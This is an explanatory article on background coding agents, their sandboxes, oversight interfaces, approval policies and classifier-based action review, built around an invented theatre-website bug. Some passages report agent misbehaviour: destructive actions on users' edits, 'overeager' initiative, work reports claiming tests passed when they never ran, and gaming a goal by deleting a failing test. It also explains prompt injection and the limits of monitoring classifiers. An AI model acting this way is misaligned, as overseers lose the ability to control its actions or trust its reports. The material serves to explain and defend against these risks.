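# Agent-based development environments: background agents, oversight interfaces and generated verification artifacts

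## What is an agent-based development environment?

An agent-based development environment is a software tool in which AI agents plan, write and test code largely unwatched. The user, usually a professional software developer, assigns tasks, follows several agents from one screen, and judges the results partly from material the agents produce, such as plans, test output, screenshots and written summaries. These products began to appear in 2024 and spread quickly. In September 2026, agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the changes people proposed on GitHub, the largest host of software projects, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

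The developer no longer has to write the code but still has to decide whether to accept it, often without having seen how the agent produced it. Software teams developed most of the checks available for that decision before agents existed, to check one another's work.

### How a team changes its software

Suppose four people maintain a theatre's ticket website. The code sits in a repository, a folder of files with a history of every change, who made it and when. A customer complains that the site rejects a valid voucher. Ana, one of the developers, finds that the customer copied the voucher code from an email with a stray space at the end, and that the site compares the entered code with the stored one character by character.

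Ana copies the repository to her laptop, starts a separate version (a branch) so that the shared code stays as it is, and edits one line. A diff displays the edit, with a minus sign before what she took out and a plus sign before what she put in:

```diff
- if typed_code == voucher.code:
+ if typed_code.strip() == voucher.code:
```

The added `.strip()` removes spaces from both ends of the typed text before the comparison. Ana also writes an automated test, a short program that runs a piece of the site's code and compares the result with the one she expects. Her test enters a valid voucher code followed by a space, and it passes if the site grants the discount. She saves both edits to the history as a "commit", sends ("pushes") the commit to the team's shared repository, and opens a pull request, a page that proposes the change, shows the diff and lets colleagues comment.

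Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, a service that runs all of the team's tests on a clean machine every time someone proposes a change. The older tests check whether Ana's one-line edit has broken the refund page, and they pass. A colleague reads the diff, asks whether lowercase codes should also work, agrees to leave that for later, and approves the change. Ana then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the shared code, and it reaches customers in the next release.

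The tests and the colleague catch different mistakes. A test covers only what somebody thought to test. If Ana had misunderstood the complaint, she would probably have written a test with the same misunderstanding, and it would have passed. A colleague who knows how the theatre sells tickets might notice the error.

### What a coding agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. An ordinary program between the model and the computer runs the loop.

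If Ana gave the voucher complaint to an agent, this program would send the model her description of the problem and a list of the available tools. The model would output a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to apply it to, for instance a search of all files for the word "voucher". The program runs the search, appends the result to the text so far, and feeds the whole text back to the model. The next three tool calls might open the file that contains the comparison, change the line, and run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the text, and the model usually tries to correct the error next. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

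That closing message is normally the work report, the agent's account of what it did and established. The session log is the accumulated record of messages, commands and command outputs. The model generates the work report as it does any other text, and nothing in the basic loop compiles the report from the log, so the sentence "all tests pass" can appear even if the tests never ran.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch announcement for one of the main products, shows two ways a maker can strengthen this connection. OpenAI trained the model on real coding tasks so that it could run tests repeatedly until they passed. It also published the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, which require the agent to cite, in its final message, the lines of code or command output that support its statements. A team can add its own instructions, such as the commands that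 run the tests, in a text file named AGENTS.md in the repository. The standing instructions require the agent to run any checks listed there after it finishes its changes, even if it changed only documentation.

An agent, unlike a chatbot, can act on results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of usage data from its own product, distinguishes the two on this basis. A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agentic tool inspects files and executes commands to carry out a multi-step task that a person has delegated to it.

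### From completion to delegation

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub's Copilot in 2021, only suggested the next few words or lines as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Assistants in a side panel of the editor came next, first as chatbots and then as agents. The agents could edit several files in response to a request in plain English, so the developer typed less but still watched the agent work and could stop it when it went wrong.

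A background agent is a coding agent that works on a delegated task without the developer watching and returns a result for later review. The programmer Willison (2026), in *17 posts tagged "async-coding-agents"*, calls this an asynchronous coding agent. In June 2025 he noticed that previews of his blog posts on social media contained stray formatting symbols. He described the fault to OpenAI's Codex, asked for a fix with passing tests, and left it alone. After 4 minutes and 12 seconds, Codex returned a change to two page templates and one new test, which passed. Two weeks earlier, he had given Google's Jules a written discussion of a feature he wanted and got back a pull request with failing tests. He was on his phone at the time and found it hard to tell how good the work was.

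OpenAI made the same distinction when it launched Codex, between "real-time pairing" and "task delegation". It expected delegation to become the normal way for engineers to produce code, and the two modes to merge. At launch, developers could follow Codex's progress live but could not redirect it during a task. The modes have since moved closer together. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub presented a feature that lets one agent session move between a desktop app, a code editor, the command line and the web. A developer can therefore start a task by hand, leave it running, and check on it from another device.

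"Watched" and "unattended" describe how a person handles a particular task more than they describe a product. The practical difference is in the evidence the person sees. Someone watching an agent sees it skip a test or try three things before one works. If they come back an hour later instead, they have the diff and whatever else the agent left behind, and have to look for the rest.

### The three parts of the arrangement

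Some background agents run on their maker's computers and others on the developer's own machine, often inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. Willison prefers the hosted version of Anthropic's agent because a mistake there is much less likely to damage a computer he cares about.

The second part is the management interface, the screen where a developer starts, follows, steers and stops one or more agents. Google (2025) made it prominent in its development tool Antigravity, arguing that agents need their own space and should not be "chatbots in a sidebar". Antigravity offered a conventional code editor for hands-on work and a separate "Manager Surface" for directing several agents at once.

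The third part is verification artifacts, which are anything an agent or its environment produces so that a person can check the work, such as a plan, a test log, a screenshot or a recording of the agent clicking through a web page. Google justifies them by arguing that delegation requires trust and that reading raw tool calls is tedious.

The makers disagree about how far developers can rely on such material. Google says in its tutorial for the current version of Antigravity that developers used to have to read the code to confirm a bug fix, whereas in Antigravity "the agent produces an artifact to prove it." When OpenAI launched Codex, it also promoted logs and test results as evidence, but said it was "essential" for users to review all agent-written code themselves before using it. If the artifacts are sufficient proof, a developer can supervise many agents with a glance at each, but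 if not, the time it takes to read code still limits how much work one person can responsibly hand out.

### The main products

The products below all accept a whole task and return finished work. They differ in where the agent runs and how much surrounding tooling comes with it.

- Devin, from the start-up Cognition, came out in 2024. It was the first widely noticed agent to take on whole programming tasks with a command line, editor and browser of its own.
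- OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service on 16 May 2025. A month earlier it had released Codex CLI, a tool with nearly the same name that runs on the developer's own computer, which is why some accounts date Codex to April.
- GitHub's Copilot coding agent followed on 19 May 2025. It shares a brand with the older completion tool but works through pull requests.
- Google announced Jules in December 2024, opened a public test version in May 2025 and released it fully on 6 August 2025.
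- Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, added background agents in 2025 and later renamed them cloud agents.
- Anthropic launched Claude Code on the web in late 2025, as a hosted counterpart to the Claude Code tool that developers were already running on their own machines.
- Google released Antigravity in November 2025. Version 2.0, from 2026, turned the management interface into an application in its own right, which runs several agents in parallel on the developer's machine and can start tasks on a schedule. The code editor is now a separate download.

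### How widely people use them

The best public measure comes from GitHub, because background agents usually deliver their work there as pull requests. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly activity report, recorded new highs for commits and pushes. EconoTimes reported that agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times the number in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. GitHub dates the upturn to around June and lists better models, better agent tools and the spread of cloud execution as possible reasons.

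Those figures imply that the remaining pull requests also increased, from roughly 90 million in March to about 150 million in September. In this count, at least, agents' drafts have added to people's work more than they have replaced it.

A year earlier the numbers were much smaller. On 1 October 2025 Willison searched GitHub for the traces that four agents leave in their pull requests and found about 2.3 million pull requests, 1.9 million of them from Codex. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because his search missed any pull request without a recognisable label, while GitHub's totals generally include private projects. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 2.3 million over several months and 110 million in one month.

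User numbers are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers. In July OpenAI began to report Codex together with ChatGPT Work, a newer product that carries out multi-step office tasks, so the totals since then don't show how many users write software. The combined figure passed 10 million that month, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) noted that it counted weekly users, not paying seats. OpenAI reported more than 35 million at its developer day in late September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), and the total was above 40 million by mid-October, according to Sina's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

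Most users probably do not supervise many agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that somewhat more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running simultaneously at some point in a given week. But tasks are getting longer. The study estimated how long jobs would take an experienced person, and the share of individual users who submitted at least one job of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

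None of these figures measures whether the work was good. GitHub's counts cover code, although Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive who presented GitHub's new products in October, said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters."

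## How does a background agent carry out a task on its own?

A background agent follows much the same steps Ana did when she fixed the voucher bug. But nobody is there to answer questions while it works, so it must start with what it needs or be able to get it along the way. An invented bug on the same invented website illustrates this.

On 20 October, a customer books seats at a London theatre for a performance on 10 November. The play starts at 7:30 pm, but the confirmation email gives 8:30 pm, and the customer arrives an hour late. Nobody at the theatre yet knows about the error or its cause. The site stores start times in universal time, which ignores summer time, and converts them to London time for the email. It used the clock setting from the day of the booking, when summer time still applied, but the clocks went back on 25 October.

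### From the request to a working environment

Ana describes the complaint in an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests, and assigns the issue to a coding agent. She could also type the request into the management interface or mention the agent in the team's chat. Cursor's documentation page *Capabilities* lists the chat service Slack, GitHub and other programs among the places where a run can start. Cursor records where each run started, along with its owner, model and branch.

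A schedule can start a task too. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes using a Mac mini with no screen to start Claude Code five times a day. The agent sorts new issues in eight repositories, repairs failing checks and builds features he requested the night before. It then opens pull requests and assigns them to him. The next run starts from whatever he has merged.

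At this point Ana's agent has her written description and access to the repository. It would stop without that access, but it would go ahead even if the description were vague. If she wrote only that an email showed the wrong time, and left out when the customer booked, the agent would be working without the one fact that explains the fault.

The service that hosts the agent now creates a sandbox, copies the repository into it and installs the packages (ready-made code from other developers) that the website depends on. Ana's team wrote a script for this when it first connected the agent. If the script fails, for instance because a package has disappeared, the task may end here. Cursor records the start, completion or failure of set-up as separate events and keeps the raw logs. However, if the agent cannot log in to an external tool, such as a database, Cursor records an error and continues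 the run without it. A developer who looks only at the result could miss that the agent never had access to the database.

The sandbox can be new or left over from an earlier task. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes both options for a service that lets other companies' programs start Google's agents. A request can create a fresh sandbox, reuse an old one with all its files and packages, or specify a new one in detail. Reuse saves setup, but leftover files and packages can make a test pass that would fail on any other machine. According to the developer Schmalbach, Google stops an idle sandbox after 15 minutes and deletes it after seven days without activity.

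### Reading, planning and editing

The model now has Ana's issue, the maker's standing instructions and any instruction file in the repository, but none of the website's code. It searches for the word "confirmation", opens the file that builds the email and runs the conversion for the performance on 10 November. The result is 7:30 pm, which is correct because the agent is running it on 12 November, after the clocks have changed. An agent could easily stop here and report that it cannot reproduce the bug. But Ana's issue includes the booking date, so the agent repeats the run with the date set to 20 October and gets the wrong time, 8:30 pm.

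It then writes a short plan to add a test that reproduces the error, correct the conversion and run all the tests. Some products can pause the agent here until a developer approves the plan, but Ana has switched that off. The session log contains the searches, the opened files and the output of both runs.

The agent can only plan around code it has found. The theatre also sends reminders by text message, and the program that sends them has its own copy of the faulty line. The agent has not searched for other copies, so its plan does not include this one.

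It edits the line that it did find:

```diff
- local_start = start_utc + current_offset()
+ local_start = start_utc.astimezone(ZoneInfo("Europe/London"))
```

The old line added today's difference between London time and universal time, while the new line looks up the difference for the date of the performance.

### Testing and repair

The new test fails immediately because the lookup needs a table of time zones that the sandbox doesn't have. The agent then issues a command to download the missing package, `tzdata`.

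The download works only if the sandbox's network rules allow it. The website is written in Python, and Ana's team allows access to the site that distributes Python packages, so the agent installs `tzdata` and adds it to the website's list of required packages. If the rules had blocked the download, the agent would have had to report the problem or find a workaround. For example, it might have written the dates of the next few clock changes into the code, and the emails would have gone wrong again when the list ran out.

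On the second run the new test passes and an old one fails. The old test sets the date to January, converts the start time of a July performance, and expects 6:30 pm, but the corrected code gives 7:30 pm. To find out whether the code or the test is wrong, the agent checks the theatre's programme. It finds that the July performance began at 7:30 pm and changes the expected time in the test. This repair is correct, but the test results would have been the same if the agent had changed the expected time without checking the programme.

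Both failures remain in the session log, but the diff shows only the final state of the code and the tests.

### The pull request and what follows

The agent commits its changes, pushes its branch and opens a pull request with the work report as the description. If it lacks permission to push, the work stays in the sandbox. Cursor records a failed attempt to open a pull request as a separate event.

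Continuous integration then runs on another machine, where a style checker rejects a line that is too long. Cursor's cloud agents try to repair such failures in their own pull requests. They leave a failure alone if a person has since pushed a commit to the branch or sent the agent a message, or if the same check was already failing on the code the agent started from. They also stop after ten repair attempts on a pull request.

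An agent in Cursor can also end its turn and wait for an event, such as a review comment, a reply in Slack or a timer. The event resumes the same conversation, with the agent's earlier work still in context. The agent can wait for up to 180 days, so a task may still be open after the developer has forgotten it.

In Ana's case, a colleague asks in a comment on the pull request whether the text-message reminders have the same fault. The agent resumes work, searches, finds the second copy of the line and corrects it too. Ana reads the diff and merges it.

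### How an agent keeps going for hours

This fix might take a few minutes. A longer task runs into the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Every file the agent opens and every test result adds text, and after some hours of work the text no longer fits.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues the task with the summary in place of the older messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the company's first model natively trained to do this, which could work on a single task over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). But details left out of the summary are no longer in the model's input. Suppose Ana's agent compacted its work after repairing the July test, and the summary recorded only that all tests pass. The later work report might not mention that the agent had changed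 the expected result in one of them, because the model would be writing from the summary, even if the session log still contained the original messages.

Instruction files avoid part of this problem because they stay in the repository, where an agent can reread them. Besides the test commands, Ana's team might write in AGENTS.md that all stored times are in universal time and that agents must not touch the payment code. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. 3Bee's *How the Dev Team Uses Claude Code* shows a CLAUDE.md file with general instructions at the top of a workspace of 41 repositories, each with its own conventions. Instructions can therefore conflict. Under the rules OpenAI published with Codex, a file deeper in the folder tree overrides one above it, and the user's direct request overrides both.

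The model usually follows these written instructions, but an agent told in AGENTS.md not to change the payment code can still change it. A team that needs certainty has to withhold access to that code.

Saved progress notes go further than compaction by letting the agent start again with an empty context. A programmer in the online discussion *Understanding how to run a fleet of agents* began by saving each of the agent's replies to a file, because he kept losing the ones he left in the command window. He later sorted the files into folders with an index, then moved his tasks into to-do and done lists. Finally, he wrote a small loop that tells the agent to take the next task and clears its context afterwards. This keeps the clutter of one task out of the next, but the agent also loses anything that wasn't written down. A false entry in the "done" list would carry over to every later task.

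A model may produce its closing message when half the work remains, so the agent also needs a mechanism that keeps it working. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) lists a command, `/goal`, that does this until the task is done. A goal works best when a program can check it. For Ana's bug, "the new test fails on the old code, and all tests pass on the new code" is a usable stopping condition, whereas "make the emails clearer" leaves the model to judge its own work. The agent could still get around the first condition by deleting a failing test. Some goals are also out of reach, so a long task needs a limit on time, money or attempts, like Cursor's ten follow-ups.

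### Isolation instead of step-by-step approval

Early coding agents often asked for permission before they ran a command. That works when someone is watching, but if an unattended agent asks five minutes into a task and the developer returns an hour after it started, the agent waits for 55 minutes. The alternative is to let the agent run most commands without asking and to limit the damage they could do.

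According to the documentation of the code editor Zed, permissions restrict which actions an agent can start, while a sandbox restricts what an action can do once it is running. The sandbox matters because a harmless-looking command can have wide effects. Running the tests, for example, executes whatever code the test files contain, some of which the agent may have just written. A sandbox limits what that code can do even if the developer approved the command without checking the code.

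When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it isolated the agent strictly. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes a temporary container that held the user's repository and had no access to the user's own computer. The container was online while it copied the repository and installed packages, then went offline before the model took control. Being offline prevented a mistaken command from deleting a remote database. It also protected against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in text that it will read, such as a web page. The agent couldn't open the page, and if the hidden text was in the repository itself, the agent had no connection over which to send the code to the attacker.

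But in that container Ana's agent could not have downloaded `tzdata`. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that users had the same problem, for example when they forgot a package during set-up, and that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. The cloud version still starts without network access, but developers can now allow it for each project, either to a list of sites or to the whole internet. OpenAI warns that this brings back the risk of prompt injection and leaked passwords, and that the agent may copy code with a restrictive licence. It advises users to allow only trusted sites and safe types of request.

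Other services have different default network settings. Google's service for developers lets the agent connect to any site unless the developer supplies a list of permitted ones, according to Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents*. The version for large organisations requires the customer to supply such a list before the agent can reach the public internet, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Both versions run the agent in a sandbox, so knowing that an agent is sandboxed tells a team little about its network access.

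Passwords and keys need separate treatment, because an agent with an open connection can leak any secret it can read. Google's service can keep them out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the password, and a relay outside the sandbox adds it on the way to the permitted site. Cursor recommends a similar arrangement for external tools and warns that a tool running inside the agent's machine exposes its settings to the agent. For especially sensitive steps, such as approving a payment, Schmalbach describes another option in Google's service, in which the run pauses, the customer's own program decides and acts, and the agent receives only the result.

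Cursor gives each cloud agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a desktop, a mouse and a browser. Ana's agent could start the ticket website, book a seat and look at the email, and Ana could take over the mouse to try the site herself. On the developer's own computer, Cursor uses a lighter sandbox. Commands can read files anywhere on the machine but write only to the project and to temporary folders, and network access is off unless the developer changes the setting. The network restriction is more important because the agent can read private documents. The agent has to ask before running commands that need full access to the system.

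Antigravity initially ran on the developer's machine. Copes explains that the project stays there and the commands run there, while the prompts and relevant code go to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the developer picks a Claude model. Google later added a sandbox for the agent's commands. DeepakNess reports in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that at launch the sandbox worked only on Macs and developers had to turn it on.

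Two newer Antigravity features differ in where the agent runs. Remote Control lets a developer manage a session from any browser while the agent continues on the original computer, as AlternativeTo's *Antigravity adds Remote Control for browser-based management of agent sessions* (2026) reported in August. Remote agents, introduced in version 2.29 in November, run in an isolated environment at Google. They copy the project from GitHub and keep working when the developer closes the browser or the computer goes to sleep, as HelenTech's *Google Antigravity 2.29 が公開。クラウドで動くリモートエージェントと音声モードを追加* reported. At launch, Google offered remote agents only to individuals on its two most expensive plans, so business accounts had to keep using the local version. TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026) reported further features for remote agents on 5 December.

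### Several agents on one code base

A developer who doesn't have to watch one agent can start another. Most people run only one or two, but Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, manages tens of thousands at once on some days.

Suppose Ana asks a second agent to redesign the confirmation email while the first is still correcting the time. If both worked in the same folder, one agent's half-finished edit could break the other's tests, or one could undo the other's work. OpenAI saw a similar problem between agents and people. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while they were working. OpenAI trained later models with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded them for leaving those edits alone. Scores on its test of this behaviour rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,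 which still left many failures.

Giving each agent its own working copy is safer. Cloud agents already have one because each has its own machine. On a single computer, developers use Git worktrees, which are extra folders that share the project's history but have their own files and branch. Worktrees do not separate everything, so two agents that test against the same database can still spoil each other's results.

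When two agents work in separate copies of the files, their edits can't conflict until someone combines them. Git, the program that keeps the history, can automatically merge edits to different parts of a file. If both agents changed the same line, Git reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what to keep.

Clashes that Git does not detect are more dangerous. Suppose the first agent also deletes the function `current_offset()` because nothing uses it any longer, while the second adds a line to the new email that calls it. Each branch passes its own tests, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict because the edits are in different files. The website then fails when sending an email. Only a test of the combined code would reveal this, so it helps to merge one branch at a time and run all the tests after each merge.

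An agent can also start subagents, each of which has its own context window, receives a defined job and returns a result. A subagent might read fifty files to find every place where the site sends a time to a customer, then return a list of three. The agent that started it needs to keep only that list in its context window, not the contents of the fifty files.

In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani argues that subagents address two weaknesses of a single agent, an overloaded context and a lack of specialisation. He writes that subagents still cannot talk to one another or share a task list, and he recommends agent teams for work that requires this. Claude Code has offered agent teams since early 2026. A lead agent divides the work among teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with each other (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*).

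More communication between agents does not always help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. This favours a coordinator with helpers over a group of peers.

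How much a team of agents gains over a single agent depends on whether the work can be split into independent parts. In an older test of research tasks, Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, and the approach did especially well on questions with several independent lines of inquiry. The parts of a program usually depend on one another more than those lines of inquiry do. Even so, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could compile version 6.9 of Linux, a large operating system, for three types of processor.

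### A thousand agents on one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of agents at Anthropic that was assigned to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The task was very different from building a ticket website, but the agents used the same tools: a command line, a file editor, Git branches and proposed merges.

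Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A researcher directed the project, and dozens of agents coordinated through a platform made for formal mathematics. Early attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively.

In November, a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, worked without the platform and without a researcher to steer them. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third of the first run's output and a proof one-seventh as long. The two runs are not directly comparable because the second used a newer model and had a head start. Anthropic gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results that the first run had already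 proved.

The setup used ordinary software. Each agent had its own small virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs of that size exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. This kind of database can handle a thousand agents writing at once, so two agents need not end up with the same task. Each agent worked on its own branch and submitted finished proofs to a shared branch, where an automatic grader checked them. The lead agent divided the problem and assigned the parts. During the run, it received 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to continue.

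The sandboxes had no internet access. They could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the repository and the database. Anthropic also used a program to check every command and file edit before it ran, so each step again needed approval, but from software instead of the developer. A second program separately reviewed the team's actions.

Fermat's theorem suits this method unusually well because the work splits into thousands of pieces, and Lean can check whether the proof of each piece is correct. Ana's bug had no check this reliable. The tests passed, but the text-message reminders were still wrong until a colleague asked about them.

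## What can a developer see and control while agents work?

Someone who knew about the theatre's text-message reminders could have mentioned them when the agent wrote its plan, before it changed any code. A management interface can display plans like this, but a person still has to read them, which gets harder when several agents are running.

### The task list and the session log

Antigravity's main window looks much like a chat program. In version 2.35.1, which Copes describes in December 2026, a sidebar lists the developer's projects, with each project's conversations below it. A project is one or more folders with their own permission settings. Ana could put the ticket website and the text-message program in one project, then open one conversation for the start-time bug and another for the email redesign. The agents in both conversations would keep running while she switched between them.

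In an Antigravity conversation, a side panel shows the plan, the changed files and any other artifacts, and the developer can comment on them there without opening a code editor. The rest of the layout depends on the kind of work the user selected at first launch. Software engineers see branches, diffs, command windows and a card for each subagent. The layout for design or office work hides Git, the command window and the diffs. Both layouts run the same agent, so a designer could have it change a website and never see the code unless they switched layouts.

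A status label shows that an agent is busy, but not whether it is making progress. One user wrote in *Bug Report*, a post on Google's forum, that Antigravity had displayed "Editing 1 file" for about an hour with no error message or cancel button, and that the file never changed. An agent running the same failing test for the tenth time also looks busy. The session log would show the repetition, but the log of a long task can contain hundreds of commands, and few developers will read it unless they already suspect a problem.

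### Alerts and messages

An agent that has stopped to ask a question does nothing until someone notices. At launch, Antigravity's Agent Manager had an inbox for requests that needed the developer and could send system notifications, according to AI Engineer's coverage of a talk by Kevin Hou, the product's engineering lead. This helped only people who had that window open. In *Tip*, a user of version 1.13.3 explained that the code editor showed "Waiting", but the button to approve the plan was in the Agent Manager. Another user, in *Feature Request*, had to search project by project for paused conversations and asked Google for a single list of everything that was waiting.

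A stopped agent can be even easier to miss in Antigravity's command-line version. The settings shown in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* make the agent ask before it uses tools but leave notifications off. A developer who has moved to another window may not notice that the agent is waiting for permission.

Other companies have built programs for managing parallel sessions. Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026), a consultancy's twice-yearly survey of software practice, discusses several, including Claude Squad, Orca, Paseo and Herdr. Most have an "attention inbox", which sorts sessions by status and puts those waiting for an answer or approval at the top. Paseo also lets developers check their sessions from a phone.

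Developers can also send messages to some agents while they work. If Ana thinks of the text-message reminders while the agent is still running its tests, she can save a round of review by telling it then. Codex did not allow this when it launched. In Claude Code, a developer can queue a message for a running cloud session from the command line, according to Anthropic. They can also pull the session into their own terminal and carry on by hand. The command-line tool cannot send a terminal session to the web, but the desktop app can. With agents that work mainly through pull requests, such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent, developers often give corrections in comments, usually after the agent has written the code.

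### Taking over, stopping and undoing

In Cursor, a developer can take over a cloud agent's desktop when doing a step is quicker than explaining it, such as logging in with a code sent to their phone. They can hand control back at any time, and the agent continues. Antigravity's browser agent instead works in Chrome on the developer's machine and asks for permission before it starts.

Stopping an agent ends its loop but leaves everything as it was at that moment. The codebase may contain a new function that nothing calls yet, or a test that no longer matches the code it tests. A command that the agent has already sent to a database will often finish anyway.

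A developer can easily undo an agent's changes to files tracked by Git. Ana's agent works on its own branch, so she can delete the branch without affecting the shared code. But Git restores only the files it tracks. If the agent tested its fix by sending the corrected email to 300 real customers, deleting the branch would not take those emails back. The developer's approval therefore matters much more before the agent sends an email than before it edits a file, but the simplest approval systems treat the two alike.

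### A prompt for every action

In the oldest arrangement, the agent asks the developer for approval before each command or edit. The developer sees the exact command, such as one that deletes a folder, and can refuse it before it runs. But each prompt shows only one step, so it won't reveal that the agent is fixing the wrong file, because each edit looks reasonable by itself.

The main problem with approval prompts is their number. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, containing about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per message. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which run programs or handle files. If each of these had needed approval, users would have had to answer about four prompts for every message they wrote, most of them for routine jobs such as listing files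 or checking the state of the repository.

People who approve dozens of harmless commands in a row tend to stop reading them. This approval fatigue makes the prompt least reliable for the rare command that needs scrutiny. It also makes people more likely to agree to something by accident. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about an approval prompt with an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked. Clicking "Run" to allow one command also changed the approval mode for all later ones, even for people who had chosen a stricter mode. A respondent conceded that this wasn't clear enough about consent and promised to pass the complaint to the team.

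### A review policy for plans and commands

A review policy sets in advance which steps need a person's approval. In Antigravity, a developer who types `/plan` before a request gets an implementation plan, and the agent waits until they click "Proceed". If the policy for artifacts is "Always Proceed", the agent continues without waiting. A separate security setting controls whether the developer must review commands and file access. Each project can have its own settings, so Ana's team could require approval for every command in the payment code and for almost nothing in the theatre's press pages.

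Reading a plan takes a few minutes per task and can reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. Ana would have had a fair chance of noticing that the plan left out the text messages, but only if she had known about them. The agent can also depart from a plan after she approves it. Without `/plan`, there may be no implementation plan to approve.

Several overlapping settings can also leave a developer unsure of what they have allowed. One Antigravity user wanted the agent to run without interruptions, but it kept stopping to ask. A reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* listed four settings to change: the security mode, the automatic execution of commands, the web addresses the agent may use, and the commands it may run outside the sandbox. The interruptions showed this user that something was wrong, but a developer who wrongly believes that a setting still protects them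 gets no such sign.

### An automatic classifier

The newest arrangement uses software to decide which actions need a person's approval. Cursor calls its version Auto-review, and Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reported in June that it had become the default. It covers shell commands, calls to external tools and requests for web pages. Each action goes through up to three checks, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*.

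1. If the action is on the developer's list of permitted actions, it runs immediately.
2. If it can run in the sandbox, it runs there, with limits on files and network access.
3. Anything else goes to a classifier, a language model that receives the action, the developer's current request and any instructions they have written for it. The classifier can allow the action, tell the agent to try another approach, or ask the developer.

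Suppose Ana has put the test command on the permitted list. Her agent runs the tests without asking, and a script that reformats the project's files runs in the sandbox. Then the agent issues a command to empty a table in a database the whole team uses. The sandbox blocks the connection, so the command goes to the classifier. Ana only asked the agent to fix the time in an email, so the classifier should refuse the command or ask her.

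Claude Code's auto mode works on a similar principle. Anthropic introduced it after cases in which the model had been "overeager" and taken initiative the user did not intend. One layer scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for hidden instructions before the text reaches the model. A second layer, a classifier, checks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment, and an organisation can specify which repositories and websites it trusts. Rules that forbid an action or require asking the developer apply before the classifier runs, so it cannot override them. Claude Code prompts the developer before deleting certain critical folders, even in its most permissive mode.

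A classifier saves the most attention because the developer sees only the unusual requests. But the classifier is a language model and can make mistakes. Cursor's documentation describes both the classifier and the permitted list as best-effort protection, not a hard security boundary, so a team still has to withhold access to anything the agent must never touch.

A classifier that looks for dangerous actions also checks less than a reviewer would. When Ana's agent changed the expected time in the July test, it edited an ordinary file in the right project, and she could easily have reversed the edit. The classifier would have allowed the edit whether or not the agent had checked the theatre's programme.

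### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many robots one person can manage at once. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before it needs attention and how long the person takes each time it does.

agents per person = (time working alone + time per check) / time per check

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes the developer 6 minutes. One full round of work and checking lasts 36 minutes. The developer can fit six checks into that time, so the estimate is 36 / 6 = 6 agents. Managing that many would require the developer to do nothing but check agents, and the agents to stop at perfectly regular intervals.

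The estimate falls when switching between agents takes time. If the developer needs 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing and find the relevant files, each check takes 9 minutes, and the estimate becomes (30 + 9) / 9, or about 4.3.

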